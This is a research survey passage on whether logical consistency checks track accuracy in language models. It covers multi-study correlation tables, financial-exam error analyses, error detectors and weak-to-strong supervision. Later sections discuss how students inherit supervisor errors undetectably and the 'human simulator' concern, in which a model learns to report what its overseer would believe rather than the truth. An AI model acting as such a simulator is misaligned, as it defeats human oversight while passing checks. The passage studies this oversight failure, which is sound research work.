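Liu and colleagues report correlations below 0.05 between transitivity and agreement with human labels, and conclude that the two aren't strongly related. They probably didn't calculate these across models, because the scores they list for ten models give quite different figures:

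| Check | Judging summaries | Ranking documents by relevance | Ordering events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner after swapping the order | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| No cycles among five items | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Opposite answer to the reversed question | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The swap test tracked agreement with human labels about as closely as the best rule in the forecasting study tracked the Brier score. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because when a model changes its verdict after a swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. The weaker models did this often. Llama 2 7B changed its verdict on 42.5% of the summary pairs, so at least 21% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong.

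The cycle test gives less information about accuracy. On the summaries, the ten models avoided cycles in 82% to 96% of the sets, while their agreement with human labels ranged from 57.5% to 73.8%.

### Logic questions that models usually get right

The relationship between violation rates and accuracy can be hard to see when all the models are very accurate. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and reworded each of them four times, for example with a double negation or in the passive voice. They count a model as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right. This measure requires gold labels, and a model that is wrong in the same way on all five versions counts as inconsistent.

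| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.24, but it would be 0.50 without the first row, so its sign depends on a single model.

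GPT-5.4 had the same overall share of consistent families, 86.6%, with and without reasoning, but its accuracy on the original questions was six points lower with reasoning. Different problems produced the same consistency score. Without reasoning, it got only half of the stacked-negation families right. With reasoning, it got 94% of them right but started answering "cannot be determined" to valid questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 of those answers were wrong.

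*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* compares 18 models on ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of related questions. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 46.7% of sets. Across the models, the gap between these two figures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

A gap like this is weak evidence about whether consistent models are more accurate. The sets contain 3.9 questions on average, and a model with 83% accuracy and independent errors would get every question right in about 49% of them. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, as with Gu and Chen's families, independent errors alone would produce roughly the gap seen for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's lead over newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more interesting, because it suggests that consistency doesn't always rise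 with each new generation.

### Chess engines

Chess provides a rare chance to change a system's strength without changing anything else. Leela Chess Zero evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and it plays better when it explores more of them. When Fluri and colleagues increased its search eightfold, to 3,200 positions per evaluation, the number of violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a discrepancy counted as a violation. If the improvement is steady, each doubling of search removes between 31% and 47% of the remaining violations. Consistency improves with strength here, but many violations remain even after a large increase in search.

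The violation rate also depends on how the evaluator chooses positions. Fluri and colleagues searched for violations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produced the largest discrepancies. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, discrepancies above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of random positions and in up to 0.2% of those the algorithm found. But discrepancies above 0.05 occurred in about 9% of the algorithm's positions, compared with 15% of random ones. The ranking of two engines by violation rate could therefore reverse if the evaluator changed the search method or the threshold.

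Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine that searches differently, and found violations of every rule. They conclude that better performance on standard measures doesn't necessarily mean greater consistency when engines differ in design. The evidence is thin because they tested only two engines and warn that technical differences prevent a direct comparison of the engines' discrepancies.

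### A pilot with heart-disease classifiers

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, trained three standard classifiers to recognize heart disease from 13 measurements. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. All three did well, with AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.900.

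One rule concerned ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate poor blood supply. Increasing it should not lower the predicted risk, but did for 77% to 87% of the patients. The neural network had the lowest average violation rate across five such rules, at 45%, but also the lowest AUROC.

With three models and 61 test patients, this ranking means little, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the rules. The labels may also be reversed, because the pilot counts 54.5% of patients as having heart disease, which is close to the share of patients in the original dataset who don't have it. If so, the classifiers would have correctly learned a backward relationship from their data, and AUROC could not detect the error because the test labels would be reversed too. The high violation rate may therefore result from a serious problem that rules based on medical knowledge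 can detect even when AUROC can't.

### Why the results disagree

Better models tend to improve at many things at once, so consistency and accuracy can rise together even if neither has any effect on the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their correlations. Their MMLU comparison allows a rough estimate of how much is left over. Suppose violations have a correlation of a with the Brier score, and MMLU error has a smaller correlation of b. If we hold MMLU error constant, the remaining correlation between violations and the Brier score must be at least

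√(a² − b²) / √(1 − b²)

however closely violations and MMLU error are related. For the combined frequentist score, this minimum is 0.78 on the market questions and 0.58 on the news questions. For the combined logarithmic score, it is about 0.34 and 0.33. Among these forecasters, then, consistency carried some information that the exam scores did not. That information might still be about general capability, which MMLU measures only roughly.

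General capability can also produce a negative correlation between consistency and accuracy. On TruthfulQA, larger models tended to be more consistent, but within the OPT family they were also less accurate.

When capability hardly varies, this source of correlation disappears. This would explain why Mancoridis and Hitzig found no clear link within a single model, and why making GPT-4o mini obey one more rule had unpredictable effects on its accuracy. An evaluator choosing between checkpoints of one student model has much the same problem, since the checkpoints differ little in capability.

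The studies also disagree because most compare very few models. The table shows 95% intervals for some of the correlations. Positive numbers again mean that more consistent models were more accurate.

| Study and check | Models or forecasters | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, conditional, market | 14 | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Paleka and colleagues, negation, news | 14 | −0.36 | −0.75 to 0.21 |
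| Liu and colleagues, swapped order, summaries | 10 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| Liu and colleagues, cycles, events | 10 | −0.11 | −0.69 to 0.56 |
| Raj and colleagues, paraphrase, shared words | 8 | −0.47 | −0.88 to 0.35 |
| Gu and Chen, reworded logic questions | 7 | −0.24 | −0.84 to 0.63 |

Most of the apparent contradictions are compatible with a modest positive correlation. The exceptions are the two strong results and the correlation of −0.77 from Raj and colleagues' other accuracy measure (interval −0.96 to −0.14).

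A narrow range of skill also weakens a correlation. Suppose the correlation is r in a varied group of models, and we then pick a group in which accuracy varies only a fraction u as much. If the underlying relationship stays the same, the correlation becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.85 across a wide range of models, it drops to 0.47 among models whose accuracy has a third of the standard deviation. The models in Gu and Chen's test were all between 93% and 99% accurate, so even a useful measure of consistency could have failed to rank them. But in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return study, coherence tracked accuracy closely even though the models' Brier scores barely differed.

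Some checks are easier than others for an inaccurate model to pass. A forecaster that keeps all its answers near 50% will have a poor Brier score but will seldom break the negation rule by much. If a group contains several forecasters like this, the correlation for negation can become negative. On the news questions, the three rules that a forecaster breaks by always answering 50% (the two conditional rules and the one that splits "either" in two) had the highest correlations by the logarithmic metric, between 0.63 and 0.75. The pattern is less clear on the market questions, where the split rule reached only 0.20, but it suggests choosing checks that a model can't pass by hedging.

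## How many wrong answers pass the checks

An evaluator who has already chosen a model may want to know which of its answers to trust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial questions, wrong answers failed consistency checks far more often than right ones, but most wrong answers still passed.

The researchers took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam, and FinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial tables. FinQA answers are free-form, and the other three sets are multiple choice. A language model altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the text, inserting irrelevant details or negating the question, and wrote three variants of each kind. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the originals and the variants.

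For each question and kind of alteration, the researchers scored the agreement among the four answers from 0 to 1 and called a score of 0.8 or more consistent. They also recorded whether the model's answer was right. With several combinations of models writing and checking the variants, this gave 23,170 observations:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
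| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were consistent and so passed the checks. Inconsistency is still a warning sign, since inconsistent answers were wrong 34% of the time and consistent ones 6%.

Both statements hold because almost 90% of the answers were consistent. There were 8.7 consistent answers for every inconsistent one, while an inconsistent answer was only 5.8 times as likely to be wrong. Dividing 8.7 by 5.8 gives 1.5 consistent errors for every inconsistent error. In general, if a share c of answers is consistent, and the error rates are e₁ for consistent answers and e₂ for inconsistent ones, the share of errors that are consistent is

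c·e₁ / [c·e₁ + (1 − c)·e₂]

If the error rates for consistent and inconsistent answers stayed the same and the share of consistent answers rose to 97%, 85% of the errors would be among the consistent answers.

Withholding every inconsistent answer would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would also remove a tenth of the answers, two thirds of them correct. That may be worthwhile, but it doesn't justify treating the remaining answers as verified.

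The 60% is less precise than it would be if all 23,170 observations came from different questions. They come from only 800, an average of 29 per question, so a few dozen difficult questions could account for most of the errors. The share also varied from 48% on the first CFA level to 83% on FinQA, although the error rates on all four sets were between about 8% and 9%.

### Why a stricter threshold barely helps

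Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations, and the curve was nearly flat above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that most consistent errors are far from borderline. For multiple-choice questions, however, the flat part follows from their formula, which is 1 minus the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum. Four answers can produce only a few scores:

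| Split of the four answers | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Three and one | 0.59 |
| Two and two | 0.50 |
| Two and two different ones | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

Any threshold above 0.59 therefore requires all four answers to match, so raising it further has no effect. The practical conclusion still holds, because even at the strictest threshold, 58% of the errors were among the consistent answers.

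The researchers also report that 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors (77.7%) repeated the same wrong answer under every variant. This equals the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice sets (248, 317 and 377), where a model passes only by giving the same answer four times. None of FinQA's 271 consistent errors counted as identical, perhaps because a model can write the same number in several ways. The 77.7% therefore seems to measure the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions, and is not evidence that the other 22.3% were less stable.

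A majority vote can't correct an error that all four answers share. More samples would help only if the right answer came up often enough to win the vote, and four identical wrong answers suggest that the model rarely gives the right one.

### Harder questions and more capable models

A high consistency score can mean very different things on different questions. On the graduate-level science questions that Ding used, the results were:

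| Model | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

The last column follows from the models' overall accuracy. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when its answers agreed, compared with 6% for consistent answers in the financial tests. An evaluator without gold labels would see high agreement in both cases and couldn't tell which error rate applied. Some of the science questions may have incorrect gold labels, which would make the 48% somewhat too high.

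*Too Consistent to Detect* suggests that as models improve, they make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors pass consistency checks. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of self-consistent errors (the same wrong answer 16 times out of 16) stayed about the same or rose slightly.

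Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. In Althoubi's tests, the reasoning mode that made wrong answers coincide more often also cut the share of questions that a model got right less than half the time, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

Voting among several sampled answers can correct few errors when a model is already very accurate. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found that sampling several answers had no meaningful effect on accuracy. GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right with a single answer to each.

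### Detecting errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* tests four kinds of error detector:

- **Probability** averages the log-probabilities of the words in the answer, on the assumption that errors are less probable.
- **P(True)** asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true".
- **Semantic entropy** samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they spread across groups.
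- **A probe** learns from gold labels to recognize errors in the model's internal activations.

The researchers tested each detector separately on self-consistent errors and on inconsistent ones, mixing each set with an equal number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets. AUROC here is the chance that a detector scores a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

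| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cross-model probe, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Cross-model probe, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because it measures disagreement among samples and the researchers selected errors whose samples agreed. Some right answers vary across samples, so by this measure the errors look slightly safer than the right answers. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, because they don't compare samples.

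Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that it doesn't help with systematic errors. It still predicted the errors of the models they tested better than a supervised detector that could in principle spot both kinds, and they conclude that arbitrary errors were a major part of the total. If arbitrary errors become rarer as models grow, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

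The cross-model probe adds information from a second model, called the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe learns to recognize errors from the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average,

(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

where the researchers choose the weight λ that works best on separate labeled data. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes had trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they had trained on the other one.

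For answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the score to 0.879, but a probe on the verifier alone reached 0.874. Most of the gain therefore came from having a more capable model read the answer. That is impossible when the model under test is the most capable one available. A 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the score to 0.845, so a weaker model can also help.

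All these probes need gold labels for training. An evaluator could train a probe on questions that people can mark and apply it to questions they can't. The results for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other give some idea of how much performance would drop. But both datasets contained ordinary science and trivia questions, and transfer to questions beyond human ability could be much harder.

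### Errors that two models share

A second model can expose a consistent error only if it doesn't make the same one. In the financial tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have produced about 45 shared errors, so the actual number was 3.5 times as high. The true excess may be larger, because the 45 appears to cover all shared errors, consistent or not, and there were 282 of those. Some excess is expected, though, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others.

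The paper's conclusion that combining models does not detect these errors is too pessimistic about a model's errors as a whole. If the 45 covers all shared errors and the two models were about equally accurate, each got roughly 440 items wrong, and the other model was right on about a third of those.

*Too Consistent to Detect* reports much less overlap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. This may be compatible with the financial results. If Llama made self-consistent errors on, say, 2% of all questions, 9.6% would still be almost five times the rate expected by chance. Free-form questions also allow more distinct wrong answers than Ding's four-option questions, on which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models often chose the same wrong option. When GPT-4.1 and Claude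 Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they agreed on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compares checking a model against its own second attempt with checking it against a different model, on a task of clicking the right point in an image. When GPT-6.1 clicked the wrong point, its second attempt landed on the same wrong point 83% of the time, while a different model did so 39% of the time. Flagging disagreements caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors with the second attempt and 14 with the other model.

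Models from different developers can still make correlated errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments with one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

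### Repeating an answer and obeying logic

Asking a model the same question 16 times tests whether its answer is stable, but not whether that answer is consistent with its answers to other questions. A model can give the same answer every time to each of two questions, even though the two answers contradict each other.

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that always answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?", usually adding that 7 and 13 divide it. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly said yes. Repeating the first question would never have revealed the error, but comparing the answers to the two questions did. A student that had learned from its supervisor to treat 3691 as composite in both questions would have passed that comparison too.

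A model can also give stable answers when questions are reworded and still be logically inconsistent. In tests by Gu and Chen, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and a passive version correctly 98.7% of the time. It answered both the original and its contrapositive correctly 72.4% of the time. A contrapositive replaces "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A paraphrase check alone would have greatly overstated the model's reliability.

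The 60% from the financial tests comes mostly from stability checks, since nine of the ten alterations leave the correct answer unchanged and only negation changes it. The share of errors that would pass an implication check or a test of conditional probabilities could be quite different, depending on the error correlation ρ for those checks.

Results also varied most between models on the negation check. Consistent errors made up 6.26% of GPT 5.5's observations on that check but 0.24% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The low figure could mean that Claude made few errors on negated questions, or that it contradicted itself so often that few of its errors were consistent. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the overall error rates or violation rates for that check.

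## How a student inherits consistent errors from its supervisor

A strong student can share its supervisor's errors because it learned the task from labels that contain them. This is a more direct cause of shared errors than coincidence, which can also produce them in models trained separately. The kind of error the supervisor made determines whether a consistency check can expose it in the student.

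### Three kinds of supervisor error

Suppose three weak supervisors label the same pairs of claims, where each pair consists of a claim and its negation. Each supervisor gets 20% of its labels wrong, but for a different reason:

- The first makes random mistakes. It gets each label wrong with a probability of 20%, whatever the claim is about.
- The second has a contradictory habit. It says yes to every medical claim and is right about everything else. Medical claims make up 40% of the pairs, and one of the two labels in each of those pairs is wrong.
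- The third follows a coherent but wrong rule. It relies on an outdated textbook, so in 20% of the pairs it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

Now imagine an ideal student that learns every pattern in its supervisor's labels and ignores whatever follows no pattern:

| Supervisor's errors | Supervisor's error rate | Supervisor's violation rate | Student's error rate | Student's violation rate |
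|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 20% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Contradictory habit | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Coherent wrong rule | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If a supervisor's errors are unrelated to the content of the claims, they average out in training and the student doesn't learn them. If the supervisor tends to say yes to medical claims, the student learns to do the same, and negation checks detect this because it accepts both a claim and its negation. If the supervisor's answers come from a textbook with consistent errors, the student learns those errors and still passes every consistency check.

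Real supervisors probably make a mixture of these errors. Suppose one follows the outdated textbook on 10% of the pairs and also flips a random 10% of its labels. Its error rate and its violation rate are both 18%. The ideal student removes the random errors but keeps the textbook ones, so its violation rate falls to 0% and its error rate only to 10%. More than half of the errors remain, but an evaluator who saw the violations disappear might conclude that the student had corrected its supervisor.

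### Random and coherent errors in training data

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the first and third kinds of error by training small language models from scratch on solved math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some datasets, while in others all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

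The score is the probability a model gives to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives to that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When they followed a coherent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% if all the solutions to a problem were equally long. The model therefore modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but not to solutions that followed the false rule.

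Models usually followed the false rule when it supplied more than half of the solutions. They preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when false solutions made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

Both patterns have exceptions. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, lost to the correct solutions, which scored 55.6%. On the main dataset, the three models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth over random errors.

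Pretraining makes a strong student more likely to resist a false rule than these models, which had no earlier training to draw on. But the student sees only its supervisor's label for each problem, not the correct solution that these models saw, and this makes it less likely to resist.

### A supervisor that prefers longer proofs

Suppose a weak supervisor has to decide which of two mathematical proofs is valid, can't follow the arguments, and picks the longer one. The student sees thousands of these choices and learns length as its standard. An evaluator then gives it four new proofs:

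| Proof | Lines | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | No |
| B | 40 | No |
| C | 25 | Yes |
| D | 12 | Yes |

The student ranks them A, B, C, D. Four of the six pairs contain one valid and one invalid proof, and the student gets all four wrong. Yet its answers are antisymmetric: the student picks the same proof when the evaluator swaps the order of the pair. They are also transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. If the evaluator asked which proof is worse, the student would reverse every answer, as consistency requires.

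Any rule that assigns each item a number and picks the item with the higher one will have a violation rate of zero on swap and transitivity checks. These checks show whether a model ranks items on a single scale, but not what the scale measures. A student that always picks the longer proof will have no violations whether the longer proof is the valid one in 80% of a test's pairs, which makes the student 80% accurate, or in 30%, which makes it 30% accurate.

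A paraphrase that changes a proof's length could expose the rule. Restating definitions and spelling out obvious steps doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so it shouldn't affect the verdict. If the evaluator pads proof C from 25 lines to 70, the student will switch its verdict from A to C, and one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

An ordinary paraphrase probably wouldn't expose the length bias. Rewording C might add two or three lines, but the verdict changes only if C becomes longer than A. Padding both proofs equally wouldn't work either. The evaluator has to suspect length in particular, but the supervisor might instead have favored dense notation, a confident tone or a famous theorem in the last line, and each of these would need its own check.

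Some wrong rules concern the content of a proof. For example, a supervisor might believe a false lemma (an intermediate result that a proof relies on) and accept every proof that uses it. Rewording the proof won't expose the error, because every valid paraphrase still uses the lemma. An implication check might expose it if the student still knows a case in which the lemma fails, since accepting the lemma contradicts that case. If the student has learned to misjudge that case too, its answers are consistent again.

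### When a student corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student will correct some of its supervisor's errors under two conditions. First, the student must usually give the same label to an example and its neighbors, such as its paraphrases. Second, many of the examples the supervisor mislabeled must have neighbors that the supervisor labeled correctly.

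Under these conditions, a student can't copy an error without also getting neighboring examples wrong that the supervisor labeled correctly. Copying the error would make the student match fewer of the supervisor's labels overall, so training pushes the student toward the correct answer.

The theorem applies separately to each group of examples with the same correct label. Let α be the share of the supervisor's labels that are wrong and w the share of its labels that the student fails to match. Let c, the expansion, measure how widely the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. For a student that always gives neighbors the same label and fits the supervisor's labels well enough, the bound is

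student's error rate ≤ w + α(1 − 3c/2)

With α = 0.2, w = 0.15 and c = 0.9, the student's error rate is at most 8%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. If c is 0, the bound is w + α, which is never lower than the supervisor's error rate.

When neighbors are paraphrases, c depends on how often the supervisor contradicts itself. If the supervisor labels one wording of a review correctly and another incorrectly, a consistent student must give both the same label, which can be the correct one. If the supervisor mislabels every wording, the student sees only the wrong label for that review. Paraphrase consistency therefore helps a student correct only the errors on which its supervisor was inconsistent.

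Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table shows the student's highest error rate in five training runs.

| Correct label | Expansion c | Supervisor's error rate | Theoretical upper bound | Student's error rate |
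|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's errors on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. The theory predicted both outcomes reasonably well, but measuring c requires knowing which of the supervisor's labels are wrong, so an evaluator without gold labels can't make these predictions.

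The choice of student matters too. A student that only counts words could learn the two-word rule exactly and copy every error.

### Errors the student can represent

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They distinguish noisy supervisors, whose labels scatter around the right answer, from biased ones, whose labels come from a slightly wrong formula. In their mathematical model, a student keeps some of the bias when it learns from biased labels, whereas one that learns from noisy labels is right on average but needs more data than it would with gold labels.

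Pulling the student back toward its pretrained state doesn't solve this. If η is the strength of the pull, the student's mean squared error is at least

(b² + η²p²) / (1 + η)²

where b² and p² are the squared biases of the supervisor and the pretrained model. With no pull, the student keeps all of the supervisor's bias. With a very strong pull, it keeps all of the pretrained model's. If the two biases are equally large, no value of η can remove more than half of the squared error.

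In one example from Somerstep and colleagues, researchers want a model to talk like a pirate. The supervisor, Falcon 7B, answers in pirate style but names the wrong actor as the star of a film. When GPT-3.5 is given some of the supervisor's answers in its prompt and writes a new answer, it keeps the style and names the right actor. Somerstep and colleagues call this refinement, and prove that training on refined labels avoids the limits of training on the original ones. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a more general theoretical model, training on either set of labels leaves some error that no amount of data removes.

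The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what the student can represent. In the movie-review test, the student couldn't reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, whereas in the pessimistic model it can learn the supervisor's wrong formula perfectly.

Li and Cai make this distinction exact for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In the simplest case, where the student could learn the truth perfectly from gold labels, the student inherits all of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent and filters out the rest.

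Suppose supervisor X has a mean squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 2, and supervisor Y has an error of 6, of which the student can represent 5. X is less accurate, but its student has an error of 2, while Y's student has an error of 5. In a synthetic experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread equally across all directions and 0.34 when they were more structured. The theory has not yet been tested on real models.

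Capability alone does not protect a student from inheriting its supervisor's errors. A stronger student knows more, but it can also represent more of its supervisor's rules. For example, if a supervisor judges proofs by their length, any language model that can compare two proofs can probably learn to do the same.

### Learning the background instead of the object

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in most of the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier that has learned to rely on the background will consistently label a cow on sand as a camel.

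Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied whether students still outperform supervisors that have learned from data with spurious correlations. In their theory, the answer depends on the share of atypical images, such as cows on sand, in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student outperforms the supervisor, given enough labeled images. The gain shrinks as the shares move apart, and the student can end up worse than the supervisor.

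For example, suppose 40% of the supervisor's training images, 10% of the student's, and 50% of the test images are atypical. If the supervisor and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the error due to backgrounds is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the supervisor and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. The student's background error is nine times the supervisor's, even though the supervisor is less biased than most.

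Experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets broadly fit the theory. When at most 5% of the supervisor's training images were atypical, students improved on it most if their own images were similarly skewed, and less as their images became more balanced. The supervisor also labels the students' images and is most likely to mislabel the atypical ones, so balancing the images tends to add labeling errors, even though it might be expected to weaken the spurious correlation.

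Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by retraining the student on the images it was most confident about, using a loss function more tolerant of wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. They didn't measure consistency, but a natural check would be to move the same animal to a different background and see whether the label changes, which is the counterpart of padding a proof.

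### Searching for truth without a supervisor

One way to avoid inheriting the supervisor's errors is to do without the supervisor and look for the truth inside the model. Contrast-consistent search, described earlier, was an early attempt at this. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) argues that truth can be identified inside a model because little else there is likely to obey the same consistency rules.

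For each question, the method's probe gives a probability p⁺ to the version that ends in "yes" and p⁻ to the version that ends in "no". Training minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes incoherence, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, two answers of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and two answers of 0.9 have a loss of 1.45.

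Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss with any way of sorting the questions, so zero loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth. They also proved that, with a corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any other way and has the same loss. The consistency condition therefore gives no reason to prefer a probe that tracks truth, and which probe training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

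Another experiment used a more realistic distraction than the random words described earlier. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each movie review came with a randomly chosen statement that Alice thinks it is positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler test, Alice classified texts by topic and gave wrong answers about companies out of dislike for capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while most answers on other topics were right.

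Contrast-consistent search made similar predictions to a standard method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests that the consistency condition contributed little even when contrast-consistent search worked.

### What a human would believe

The Alice experiments illustrate a more general worry in a simple setting. A student trained on a supervisor's labels might learn to say whether a claim is true, or it might learn to say whether the supervisor would call it true. These two rules give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the labels fit the second rule. A student that learns the second rule from a human supervisor is called a human simulator.

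Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist even with better consistency checks. Representing what other people believe helps a language model predict what they write. Those beliefs also tend to satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge, so a method that adds more rules could still find somebody else's beliefs.

A human simulator's performance on consistency checks depends on whom it simulates. A faithful simulation of a hasty reviewer would repeat the reviewer's contradictions, while a simulation of a careful person with a coherent but mistaken view would pass. Training a student to be more consistent could therefore move it from simulating the hasty reviewer to simulating the careful but mistaken person, without making it more accurate.

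The evidence from Alice is only suggestive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, without representing Alice's beliefs at all.

Collin Burns, who co-invented contrast-consistent search, has replied that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, since a model of internet text would benefit from representing many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

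### Internal Coherence Maximization

Another reply is that truth doesn't have to be the only coherent option. It may be enough for truth to be the most salient one, meaning the one that a strong pretrained model finds most natural. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a method on this idea called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

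α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

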